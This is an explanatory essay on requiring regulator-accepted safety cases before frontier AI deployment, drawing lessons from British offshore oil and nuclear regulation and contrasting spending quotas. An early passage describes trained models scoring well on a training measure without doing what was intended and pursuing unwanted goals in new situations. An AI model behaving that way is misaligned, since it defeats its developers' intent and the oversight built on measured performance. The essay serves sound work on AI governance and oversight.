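# Regulator-accepted safety cases as a condition for deploying frontier AI

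## What it means to make an accepted safety case the condition for deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write them, and in several British industries a company may not begin work until an outside body has accepted its case. The offshore rule followed the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988. Researchers and some governments have since taken an interest in safety cases for AI. In the strictest version of the idea, a developer could release one of the most capable AI systems only after a regulator or another independent body had accepted a safety case for it. The decision would not depend on how much the developer had spent on safety.

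The duty holder is the company that has to write the safety case and keep it true. The reviewer is the outside body that assesses the case. Acceptance is the reviewer's formal decision, without which the activity may not lawfully begin or continue. Approval by an AI company's own safety board would not be acceptance in this sense.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models rather than programming their behaviour line by line. In training, an automatic process adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model's outputs score well against some measure of success. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can go wrong. The measure usually captures only part of what the developer wanted, so a model can score well without doing what was intended. And no set of training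 examples covers every situation, so a model that behaved well in training may pursue something unwanted in a new one. Alignment is the work of making a model aim at what its developers intend. Alignment matters for safety cases because a developer can defend a weak model by showing that it cannot do serious harm, while the case for a strong model has to rest on safeguards or on the model not doing harm it is capable of.

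### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a primary school wants to serve hot lunches to a pupil with a severe peanut allergy. Its claim is that lunches in the dining hall are safe for this pupil. The cook's argument is that peanut can reach the plate only through the ingredients, shared pans or another child's food, and that the school has closed off each route. Her evidence is the suppliers' ingredient lists, a cleaning log, swab results and a seating plan. The context is this kitchen, this menu and this pupil, so the case does not cover a school trip. She also relies on assumptions she has not checked, such as that the suppliers label their products correctly.

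A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the safety case. If the maker of the curry sauce changed its recipe in March, the January ingredient list in the file is no longer reliable evidence. If parents sometimes bring in birthday cakes, every document in the file may still be accurate, but the cook missed a route, so closing the other three isn't enough to establish safety. A mild reaction last Tuesday would count against the claim itself. Much of a competent review is a search for defeaters, and a careful author will have looked for them first and written down the answers.

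*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a case slightly differently, into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, with assumptions falling under scope. The objective must concern an outcome, so "the kitchen follows the allergy guidelines" and "we tested the food by the best available method" would not qualify. In the paper's illustrative sketch for an AI model, the objective is that the probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The scope records who can use the model and through what channel. The developer also allows a margin for improvements after release, including a year of better prompting and supporting software, and must write a new case if improvements exceed that margin.

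### From submission to withdrawal

In an acceptance regime, the duty holder submits its case before the activity starts, together with the evidence or access to it. The reviewer assesses whether the evidence supports the lower-level claims, whether those claims together support the top-level one, and whether the stated scope matches what the company plans to do. The reviewer may ask for a missing test, an explanation of an odd result or an independent repeat of an experiment, and the duty holder answers or amends the case. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a similar process as a loop. A writer sends the case to a red team, whose job is to attack it, and the red team either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also return it. The loop, which comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, mainly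 serves decisions inside a company, whereas a legal requirement of acceptance moves the final decision to a regulator outside it.

A reviewer can accept a safety case with conditions, such as a limited number of users at first, a particular kind of monitoring, or an expiry date. The duty holder then has to keep the case accurate, revising it whenever it changes the system or new evidence turns up. A large enough change requires fresh acceptance. If the case fails and nobody can repair it, the reviewer withdraws acceptance and the activity has to stop. Withdrawal would work well enough for a model that the developer runs on its own computers, since the developer can switch it off. It would do little about a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) the developer has published. Nobody can recall the copies, so the first decision is nearly the only control the reviewer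 has over that kind of release.

Requiring a company to write a safety case is different from requiring a regulator to accept it before deployment. American meat and poultry processors must write a plan that identifies the hazards at each stage of production and the points at which to control them, but they don't need approval before they operate. Inspectors can later find the plan inadequate. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals was looser still, requiring firms to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) cites a survey in which about 80% of facilities reported acting on at least some of what they had planned. However, the Massachusetts programme aimed at savings that made economic sense for the firms, and an AI developer can't expect such savings when its hazard analysis points towards postponing a launch.

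### Duties to spend

The main alternative in AI policy is an effort-based obligation, which requires developers to devote a set amount of money, staff or computing power to safety. In a paper published in *Science* in May 2024, Bengio and colleagues recommended that large technology companies and public funders put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. OpenAI had already pledged in July 2023 to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, on working out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It set up a team called Superalignment to do this work.

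Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, which then numbered about 25. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One said the company had never settled how to count the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to *Fortune*, which ran the story. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had at times been "struggling for compute".

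Some of this was bad drafting, which a statute could avoid by defining the unit, the period and the total. Effort would then be easy to count, especially computing power, which leaves physical traces. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites work showing that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Proposals of this type remain under discussion, including one from the AI Futures Project, a research group, for minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research. An inspector would have more trouble separating safety research from research that makes models more capable, since legitimate safety work can do both, and a company with a quota to fill would count borderline work as safety research.

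Even if spending is labeled honestly, a developer's accounts show only how much it put into safety, not how much risk remains. Gan's economic model illustrates the difference. Gan fixes a budget for extra safety computing, measured by the services that customers give up, and calculates how far it lowers the chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 51% if it started at 75%, and to 14% if it started at 25%. These figures come from a scenario built on assumed risks and are not forecasts, but the remaining risk differs more than threefold for the same budget, and no audit of spending could reveal which case applies. In either case, a developer could meet its quota in full and still be about to deploy a system that no reviewer should accept.

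A spending quota can also require too much, since a developer with a modest model might need very little money to show that it is safe. Under an acceptance rule, the work required grows with the danger because, as Bengio and colleagues remark, safety is easier to demonstrate when a system's capabilities are limited.

Effort still has some value, because rejecting every safety case does not produce the science that a good one would need. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. Public money or a levy could pay for research that no single developer would fund. Bengio and colleagues asked for both the one-third share and safety cases in the same paper, which seems right, as long as nobody treats the one-third share as proof that a system is safe, which only a safety case could establish.

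### What sort of rule this is

A results-based obligation is a duty to reach a stated outcome, whatever effort it takes. The requirement to have a safety case accepted fits this label only loosely. An inspector can measure whether a factory meets an emissions limit, but no instrument measures the probability that an AI model will contribute to a disaster next year. The reviewer has to make a judgement about harm that has not happened, and the outcome the duty holder must achieve is a safety case the reviewer will accept.

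Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's activity they regulate. Technology-based rules tell a firm what equipment or methods to use, performance-based rules set the output it must reach, and management-based rules require it to study its own hazards and plan for them. They argue that the best type depends on how easily government can measure the output and how similar firms are to each other and over time. Performance-based rules suit output that is easy to measure, and technology-based rules suit a uniform, stable industry. The case for management-based rules is strongest when output is hard to measure and firms vary or change. Frontier AI seems to fit this last case, because the output that matters most is a catastrophe that everyone hopes never to observe, and the developers, though few, change their methods quickly.

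The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a report for the American pipeline safety regulator, classes "safety case regulation" with management-based regulation, as a rule about means. The report's closing chapter, *Summary Assessment*, adds that people often call management-plan regimes "performance-based" although these regimes do not require any specific outcome. This classification is compatible with Buhl and colleagues' view that the defining feature of a safety case is its argument about outcomes. The law requires developers to use a particular means, writing a convincing case and keeping it true, even though the case itself must be about outcomes. Requiring acceptance makes the rule stricter than an ordinary planning duty, because the regulator can still reject a thorough and sincere plan. "Results-based" is a fair name for that strictness, but it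 is misleading if readers take it to mean that someone has measured the safety of the system.

Buhl and colleagues also compare safety cases with fixed rules. Rules are usually short and public, and an inspector can easily check whether a developer has followed them. But whoever writes the rules has to know which precautions to require, and experts have little confidence that any particular list would be enough for frontier AI. A safety case leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows the system best. But enforcement then depends on the reviewer's judgement, which outsiders find hard to check and which an industry may learn to influence.

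Measurable outcomes do not guarantee honest compliance either. Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) notes that Volkswagen evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years, and that some medicine bottles passed a child-resistance test but were so awkward that adults left them open. The equivalent here would be a safety case written to get past the reviewer. Coglianese and Lazer use a calculation to show where the temptation comes from. A firm thinks a hazard study has a 10% chance of uncovering a saving worth $1 million, and another 10% chance of uncovering a fix that helps only the public, costs the firm $2 million, and will become compulsory once the regulator hears of it. The expected gain is $100,000 and the expected loss is $200,000, so a firm that is free to choose would not do the study.

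If deployment requires an accepted safety case, a developer can't choose to leave its system's risks unstudied, because it can't make the case without a study. It still has some reason, though a weaker one, to study the risks less rigorously and say little about what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that when firms have to carry out their plans at their own expense, the regulator needs to see the underlying data and needs staff who can judge it. In their own example, the US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant under its jurisdiction, but a 2002 government audit found that the inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plants' hazard plans.

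### Catastrophes too rare to count

A regulator could also regulate results by waiting to see them. New Zealand's experience with buildings shows that waiting can be expensive even when the harm is ordinary. In the early 1990s the country adopted a building regime that set goals and left the methods open. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study of that regime, reports that it demonstrably failed and that a more conservative one, still based on performance, replaced it in 2004. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate of NZ$11.3 billion for the liability from leaky homes. Leaks do eventually become visible, however, and there were enough of them to count.

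A disaster-free record cannot practically show that the risk of a rare catastrophe is below a very low limit. If the true chance of disaster is *p* per system per year, the probability of seeing none in *n* system-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A clean record rules out a given *p* with 95% confidence only if that probability is below 5%, which takes roughly 3/*p* system-years. At the one-in-ten-million limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, that is about 30 million system-years. Ten AI models running for thirty years without a disaster would rule out only a yearly chance above about 1%, roughly 100,000 times the limit, and even this assumes that the models don't change.

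The National Academies' report observes that firms may underestimate their liability in lawsuits after an accident, because they do not believe the accident will happen or because bankruptcy and insurance cap what they would pay. The report considers penalties after the fact unacceptable as the only control when the harm is catastrophic. Regulators can learn from near misses, which are more common than disasters, but near misses may not track the risk of a major accident closely enough to base an enforceable limit on them.

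The same scarcity of events makes it hard to tell whether safety-case regimes work. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) makes the same point about rules against rare failures in general. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They also report that most practitioners in surveys consider safety cases effective, while critics think they create false assurance. Much of what anyone can learn therefore comes from studying particular regimes closely, including their failures.

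### Who has to show it, and how safe is safe enough

If nobody can wait for the outcome, someone must bear the uncertainty before deployment. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, lists the burden of proving compliance among the ways outcome-based rules differ from one another. Under many laws, a product may stay on the market until a regulator shows that it is dangerous, so gaps in the evidence favour the seller. When a safety case is required, the system is instead presumed unsafe until the duty holder argues convincingly that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues want this for frontier AI because tests can easily miss a dangerous capability and governments may not quickly build the expertise to find it themselves.

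This shift means that when the evidence is thin, a reviewer who applies the presumption will hold back some systems that would have done no harm, along with whatever good they would have done. How much good is lost depends a great deal on how often the evidence is thin, and it is thin now for the alignment of highly capable models.

The burden of proof also needs a standard. In Britain the usual one is ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), which requires the duty holder to cut risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. Suppose a further safeguard would cost £3 million and reduce expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) by £2 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company would normally have to install it, because £3 million is not grossly more than £2 million. If the safeguard cost £100 million, the company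 could decline. How much more counts as "grossly" is again a matter of judgement.

American regulators have considered importing the approach for chemical plants. ISHN's *NIOSH withdraws support for safety case approach to chemical facility safety*, a trade-press report, describes a framework under which companies would have to show in writing that they had reduced risks to this level. The US Chemical Safety Board backed the framework and saw it as making the company, rather than the regulator, responsible for continually reducing the risk of major accidents.

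ALARP compares a risk with the available ways of reducing it, so it does not by itself set a ceiling. A very dangerous activity would pass if nobody knew how to make it safer. A rule that used ALARP for frontier AI would also need a level of risk above which the reviewer refuses whatever the cost of improvement, and some agreement about which further measures a competent developer could have taken. An engineer on an oil platform can estimate what another fire wall would cost and what it would prevent. AI developers can estimate the cost of another month of alignment research, but they cannot yet say with any confidence how much risk it would remove.

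## Offshore oil and gas: no operation without an accepted case

Britain has required accepted safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, in response to the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994), the disaster began when one shift removed a safety valve from a pump and the platform's permit system failed to alert the next shift, which tried to start the pump. The first explosion disabled the control room and the main power supply, and the fire burst a pipe carrying gas from a neighbouring platform. Smoke entered the accommodation block, where some of the crew had gathered, but nobody made a concerted attempt to evacuate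 them. Of the 61 survivors, 28 got out of the block by ropes and hoses or by jumping into the sea.

Cullen reported in November 1990 with 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The central one was that every offshore installation should be required to have a safety case accepted by the regulator. He also wanted a single regulator for offshore safety, a responsibility the Departments of Energy and Transport had shared. In April 1991 that responsibility passed to a new Offshore Safety Division within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

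Chemical plants on land already had to send safety reports to HSE, but those reports only had to supply information. In his 1992 paper *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell, then the division's chief executive, gave two reasons for requiring the regulator to accept offshore safety cases. First, if the law makes a company demonstrate that its arrangements are adequate, it would be inconsistent for the regulator not to rule on the demonstration. Second, offshore workers have a stronger claim to the extra assurance because they are isolated and live next to the hazard.

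### Three versions of the regulations

The first regulations, made in 1992, took effect in May 1993. They required separate cases for different stages of an installation's life, and a new submission every three years. The 2005 regulations instead require one case for the installation's whole life, which the company revises as things change. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that a production platform lasting 25 years would have needed about 16 submissions under the old rules and 6 under the new ones, assuming four major modifications. One purpose of the change was to move HSE's staff from reading cases to inspecting installations. HSE wanted to avoid a culture of "paper safety", in which documents improve without making platforms safer.

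The 2005 version also dropped the explicit requirement for quantified risk assessment, which estimates the probability of accidents and the number of people they would kill. The case now had to show that the company complied with safety law, rather than that risks were ALARP. Since that law already requires companies to reduce risks as far as reasonably practicable, HSE did not regard the change as lowering the standard.

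The third version of the regulations followed the April 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed eleven people and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The European Union responded with a directive modelled largely on the British system, which Britain implemented through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015). These required safety cases to cover major environmental damage and each company to write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents. Companies had until July 2018 to update the cases for existing installations.

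### What acceptance means in law

It is an offence to operate an installation without an accepted safety case, or to fail to follow the case once HSE has accepted it. The case mainly concerns major accidents. The 2015 regulations define these to include a fire, explosion or loss of well control that causes, or has significant potential to cause, death or serious injury, and any other work accident that kills or seriously injures five or more people.

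Acceptance certifies less than an outsider might suppose. In HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, a set of instructions to inspectors, acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe". It means that the document contains a reasoned case. HSE's legal adviser suggested three tests for this:

- The case contains all the facts that the regulations ask for.
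- Nothing suggests a breach of safety law on major accident hazards, beyond trivial ones, or the case includes a plan to put each breach right.
- The demonstrations are not deficient. They would be deficient if the company had identified its hazards too poorly to base decisions on, for example, or if it could reasonably do more to reduce risk.

"Demonstrate" here means "show" rather than "prove", and HSE tells its inspectors to rely on professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny. They decide whether to accept a case from the document and the company's answers to their questions, without verifying either. Separately, the company must have independent specialists examine the equipment on which safety depends, and HSE's inspectors later visit the installation to check whether it matches its case. HSE treats a deliberately misleading case as a serious contravention, because it would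 have accepted the case on the basis of false information.

A reviewer of frontier AI who adopted this standard would take the developer's test results on trust. The reviewer would need an equivalent of the offshore inspector who later visits the installation to check whether the fire pumps work.

### One case through assessment

A company developing a new production platform first sends HSE a design notification, early enough for HSE's comments to influence the design. HSE does not formally accept or reject the design. The company must then submit its safety case at least six months before production starts. HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives a timetable for those months.

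On day 1 HSE assigns its staff. A case manager has overall responsibility for the assessment, an assessment manager coordinates the specialists, and a separate decision maker rules on the case. By day 15 HSE has done a first review, and it returns the case if it has little prospect of acceptance. Otherwise the assessment manager tells the specialists which parts to assess. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* covers more than a dozen subjects, including diving, corrosion, human factors and well engineering.

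Suppose the process engineer finds no support for the case's assumption that the crew can isolate a gas leak within two minutes. The engineer raises an "assessment issue", a written query that the company must answer formally. The company might send records of drills, fit a valve that closes automatically, or redo the calculation with a longer time. If the answer is inadequate, the engineer sends it back.

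The company has until day 104 to reply to issues. Between days 85 and 120 the assessment manager reviews progress and may propose a later decision date if replies are late or poor. The case manager and then the company must both agree to the new date. The specialists finish by day 170, the assessment manager makes a recommendation by day 175, and the decision maker decides by day 180. The timetable is 90 days for drilling rigs and for changes to existing installations. HSE has separate procedures for disagreements between professionals and for finely balanced decisions.

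Oil & Gas Journal reported that, for the first round of cases, HSE promised not to reject a case before giving the company a chance to resolve the issues. HSE would give the company and the workforce its decision in writing. The company could then ask for a review by HSE's director general and two deputies, who would invite the installation's safety representatives to comment.

After HSE accepts the case, the company writes its answers into it. Under the 2005 rules, the company could begin construction for a major modification, or "material change", while HSE was still assessing the revised case, but could not operate the modified installation until HSE had accepted the revised case. The company must also review the whole case thoroughly every five years, and HSE can order a review at other times.

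### What the principles demand of an argument

HSE publishes the standards its assessors apply. The 2006 edition of *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* contains 36 principles, with explanations. Many concern equipment specific to oil and gas, but several cover ways a risk argument can be misleading, and these would apply to other technologies.

Under APOSC, a company may set minor risks aside, but it must not divide a risk into so many pieces that each looks trivial while the total remains substantial. Risk figures can also mislead for platforms that are normally unattended. If crews are on board for a tenth of the year, the risk per calendar year is a tenth of the risk per year of presence, although the platform is no safer while they are there. APOSC therefore recommends measuring risk per year of presence in such cases.

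Companies also have to consider sequences of failures, such as a gas release followed by a failure to isolate it. They have to allow for the accident damaging the emergency systems, as happened on Piper Alpha. Where a defence depends on people, the company has to show that they can do the task reliably when needed.

Assessors must pay particular attention when a company uses quantified risk assessment to justify leaving out a safety measure. If engineering judgement or established good practice favours the measure, the company must explain in detail why it would leave it out. A standard below recognised good practice is not normally acceptable, though a company may argue that a different method is at least as safe.

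The industry has typically treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for an individual as the most it could tolerate. For deciding whether a safety measure costs too much, the 2006 edition starts from £1 million per life saved and multiplies by at least six, to allow for uncertainty and for accidents that kill many people at once. Suppose a new fire wall would cost £4 million and save an average of 0.8 lives over the platform's lifetime. That is £5 million per life, below the £6 million threshold, so the company would normally have to build it. If the wall would save only 0.4 lives, it would cost £10 million per life, and the company could argue against building it. HSE suggests a multiplier above six for very novel designs, which seems right for any technology with a short record.

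Assessors can use these principles because they have examples of good practice to compare a case with. An assessor who doubts a company's calculation about a fire wall can ask what other competent operators do.

### The first wave

The law gave operators until 30 November 1993 to submit cases for installations that were already running. They sent 215 cases for existing installations and designs, all on time except one from Norway that was a day late. Some had pages missing or in the wrong order. Shell's British exploration company had to write 29, more than any other operator. Each was 300 or 400 pages long and cost £1 million to £1.5 million to produce. The work also identified needed improvements that cost an average of about £20 million per installation.

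Amerada Hess, another operator, wrote one of the early trial cases, for a floating production vessel. Its team studied 36 ways oil or gas might escape and then looked at what a crane might drop. They concluded that a dropped load could threaten the vessel only if it landed on the flexible pipes from the seabed. The company rerouted loads, improved its lifting procedures and added fire protection to two pieces of equipment.

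HSE had been hiring to prepare for this. Its first recruitment round for offshore specialists drew 533 applicants, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 24 July 1991 vol 195 c617W* (1991). Barrell reported that the division had grown from about 100 staff in April 1991 to 226 a year later, including 108 inspectors. He also reported that it aimed to have about 400 staff by April 1994. The government had promised to raise the budget from £13 million to £35 million over four years. Even so, in 1992 there were about two cases for every inspector, and each case probably needed several kinds of specialist.

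HSE and the industry therefore agreed on 61 "exemplar" cases for HSE to assess first, including at least one from each operator. The operators could use the feedback to improve their other cases, and HSE's staff would get practice on a range of installations. This seems a sensible way to start a new regime, because a company that has misunderstood the standard learns of its mistake from one case instead of all 29.

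Existing installations could keep operating while HSE assessed their safety cases. The *Journal* gave the end of this period as November 1994, but *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996), written by an HSE inspector who had worked on the assessments, gave it as 30 November 1995. The first round of assessments therefore took up to two years. By the deadline, HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations and refused none.

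The absence of refusals may mean that the process worked as designed, with HSE raising problems early and companies fixing them. Baily describes considerable discussion over some cases and many worthwhile improvements. But HSE was also under pressure to accept cases, because a refusal would have shut down a working installation. Companies could not finish all the necessary improvements in time, so HSE accepted many cases on the basis of promised work. In some cases that work included better analysis as well as better hardware, so HSE accepted the safety argument before the company had completed it. By 1996, with the industry cutting costs, companies were reconsidering some of the promised measures and proposing alternatives.

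Accepting promises is harder to defend for an AI system that has not yet been deployed than it was for platforms that were already running, because acceptance would add a new risk rather than let an existing one continue.

Assessment competed with inspection for the same people, and HSE's wish in the 2005 revision to move staff back to inspection suggests that inspection had lost considerable staff time. Enforcement continued, however. Hansard's *HC Deb 20 June 1995 vol 262 cc215-6W* (1995) shows that improvement notices (orders to put something right) rose from none in 1991–92 to 34 in 1994–95, though the division was also growing. HSE then used the accepted cases to guide inspection. It drew up a rolling three-year plan for each installation, based partly on the weaknesses assessors had found, and inspectors checked whether companies were keeping their promises.

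Baily warned that practice offshore could easily drift from the accepted case. Project teams on land had usually managed the writing, using many consultants who left once HSE had accepted the document. Crews found the document hard to relate to their daily work.

### Whether it made platforms safer

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, published in 1995, is the source of the best-known figure. According to Baily, it estimated that the safety case regime had reduced average individual risk, the chance that a given worker dies in a year, by about 70%. The estimate rested on a sample of figures from the operating companies, and HSE's own Offshore Safety Division wrote the annex on risk.

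If a company runs the same risk model before and after it moves a valve or strengthens a wall, many of the model's errors affect both results and partly cancel out. A large fall in the estimated risk is then fair evidence that the company found and reduced hazards. The comparison also gives an idea of which changes mattered most.

But modelled risk can fall without a fall in deaths. Both calculations omit any hazard that nobody identified, and models poorly capture events like the failed handover that led to the Piper Alpha explosion. The companies also had an interest in showing that their spending had worked. According to Baily, managers themselves doubted how far to trust the numbers. Smallman (1994), in *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, called the regulations a major step in the right direction but listed quantified risk assessment and the concepts of ALARP and acceptance among their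 problems.

Accident records could not have settled by 1995 whether safety had improved. Suppose a workforce of 20,000 offshore workers had one disaster every 15 years that killed 150 of them, an average of 10 deaths a year. Reducing the disaster rate by 70% would mean one every 50 years. The chance of a decade without a disaster would rise from about 51% to 82%, so a quiet decade would be weak evidence of improvement.

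It is also unclear how much of any reduction the acceptance rule caused. HSE acknowledged that several factors contributed, including the industry's own initiatives after Piper Alpha. Before Cullen reported, operators were already reviewing the position of emergency shutdown valves and fitting equipment to cut off gas pipelines at the seabed. By late 1991 they had checked 400 valves and moved 150. The industry estimated that it spent £1 billion immediately after the disaster. Operators did some of this in anticipation of the new rules, so the regime deserves part of the credit, but there is no comparison group to show how much.

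Estimates of the cost vary too. HSE put the cost of complying with the safety case regulations at £1.2–1.4 billion, and the cost of all Cullen's recommendations at £2.3–2.6 billion, about 80% of it for hardware. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995) reported that the operators' association put the cost of meeting the new offshore regulations at £5 billion. HSE and the association may have counted different things, since companies did not normally record safety spending separately.

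Later evaluations relied mostly on opinion. Burger (2019) reviewed the 2015 regulations in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, surveying companies, safety representatives and HSE inspectors and following up with workshops and interviews. In the survey, 20 of 21 company respondents, 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards. Burger concluded that the regime had achieved its objective. Forty-nine answers are too few to support that conclusion, especially when they come from people who work within the regime and whom HSE reached largely through trade bodies and its own staff. The survey does show that the companies want to keep the system, even though they pay for it and it can close their installations.

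The same respondents were less impressed by the 2015 changes. Only 6 of 21 company respondents thought these had improved the regime further, and 8 disagreed. Some cases had grown past 1,000 pages, which put workers off reading them. Companies complained that inspectors differed over how much detail they wanted, and one inspector worried that assessment could turn into a checklist. Moving 320 installations to the new rules cost the industry about £43 million, far more than the roughly £2.6 million that HSE and its partner department charged for assessing the submissions.

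### Inspectors and the later record

A regime that accepts cases on paper needs enough inspectors to check them at sea, and HSE has had trouble keeping enough. Energy Voice, an industry news site, reported that the offshore division was at least 15% short of inspectors from early 2010 to April 2013, when it had 107 full-time-equivalent inspectors. It had nearly the same number in 1992, when it was still recruiting for the first wave of cases.

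One accident showed how little spare capacity HSE had. In March 2012 a serious gas leak shut Total's Elgin and Franklin fields for most of a year. The investigation took up 24 inspectors, more than a fifth of the 2013 total, and HSE also bought in 346 days of outside help. Over 2012–13 the division started less than half its usual number of other investigations, and its inspections fell by about 15%. Enforcement actions against oil companies dropped to 15 in 2012, from an average of 37 over the previous four years. The simpler explanation for that drop is that fewer inspectors were checking, though companies may have been complying better.

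In April 2013 HSE merged the Offshore Safety Division with its mines and gas pipeline inspectorates to form a new Energy Division, whose head worked in Bootle, near Liverpool, rather than Aberdeen. The unions RMT and Unite said this went against Cullen's recommendations that the offshore regulator should be a discrete unit and that it should have a clear identity and strong influence within HSE, and they feared it would dilute specialist knowledge. The operators' association was also surprised and concerned. HSE replied that the number of offshore specialists had not changed, that its offshore work would continue as before, and that the larger division could share skills. It was also recruiting 19 more offshore inspectors, with salaries for some specialists starting above £87,000, despite a general freeze on civil service hiring.

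The longer record is mixed. In 2006 the head of the offshore division, Taf Powell, wrote that incidents had fallen and that he believed the 1992 regulations had played a significant part. An independent review after Deepwater Horizon, chaired by the engineer Geoffrey Maitland, found the British system robust on the whole. By 2018, however, HSE was warning the industry that its safety performance had stagnated, according to HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025). The industry responded by adopting principles for its leaders, and between January 2022 and October 2024 HSE inspected a sample of production companies to see what they had done about the warning. The law required every installation operating in 2018 to have an accepted safety case, so HSE could learn that progress had stopped from inspection and performance data more than from the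 cases.

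## Nuclear power: numerical targets, expert judgement and permission in stages

HSE makes one main decision about a new offshore platform before production starts. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over from HSE's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate in 2011, makes a series of decisions, from early construction to the clearing of the site, and each needs a safety case suited to that stage. ONR publishes figures for the level of risk that is too high and the level that is too low to justify an inspector's time. Since Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast, the nuclear regulator has also had to judge safety software that testing alone could not show to be reliable.

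### The licence and its hold points

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company needs a site licence from ONR before it installs or operates a nuclear reactor. ONR can attach any conditions it considers necessary for safety. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) puts the number of standard conditions at 36. Condition 23 requires the company to produce an adequate safety case and use it to work out the limits within which the plant must run. Other conditions cover changes to the plant and regular reviews of the case.

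The conditions also let ONR create hold points, which are steps the company may not take until the regulator agrees. According to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of an official study group (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the regulator can require documents for its approval, require its consent before a particular operation or phase of construction, and direct the company to take specified actions. Loading the first fuel is a typical hold point. At Sizewell B, the inspectorate would not allow fuel loading until it had approved the safety case for the whole protection system (Hansard, 1990).

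By the time a reactor is ready for fuel, its owner has spent most of the money, so a refusal would be ruinous. That puts pressure on the regulator to agree, much as HSE was under pressure to accept cases for platforms that were already running. Earlier hold points reduce this pressure by revealing disagreements while the owner can still change the design cheaply.

The safety case develops along with the plant. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition of the principles its inspectors use, describes an early design case as largely a statement of intent, claims and principles. A case for operation needs developed arguments and evidence. At every stage the company must also consider later stages, including how it will dismantle the plant. About every ten years it reviews the whole case. Sizewell B has reached its third such review, and ONR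 (2025) notes that the operator would like to extend the station's life by at least 20 years, to 2055.

ONR's inspectors check samples of a safety case rather than all of it. They look more closely where the risk is high, the design is new or the company's record gives them reason to. Where the hazard is great or the risk poorly understood, they may concentrate on what could happen and give less weight to estimates of how likely it is.

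A reviewer of frontier AI could also use hold points, deciding separately on internal use, release to a few customers and general release. The evidence for one step would then not have to justify the next.

### Assessing a design before there is a site

Generic Design Assessment lets a reactor vendor submit a design to ONR and the environmental regulators before anyone has applied to build it. The process is voluntary and runs in steps. If ONR is satisfied at the end, it issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation. Whoever builds the reactor still needs a site licence and permission at each hold point, but the main questions about the design should be settled by then.

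The first four designs to finish were all large reactors, and all four received the confirmation.

| Design | Assessed | Time taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | 2007–2012 | About 5 years | Construction at Hinkley Point C; chosen again for Sizewell C |
| AP1000 | 2007–2017 | Nearly 10 years, including a pause of over two years | Nobody has built one in Britain |
| UK ABWR | 2013–2017 | Nearly 5 years | Nobody has built one in Britain |
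| UK HPR1000 | 2017–2022 | About 5 years | Nobody has built one in Britain |

The unbroken run of approvals leaves out two other designs that entered in 2007 and dropped out the following year. It also doesn't show what vendors had to change in the approved designs. In the third step of the UK EPR assessment, HSE raised a formal issue about the reactor's control systems. The vendors, EDF and Areva, responded by adding a backup that did not use computers, lowering the reliability they claimed for their computer systems, and stopping less important systems from sending signals to the protection system.

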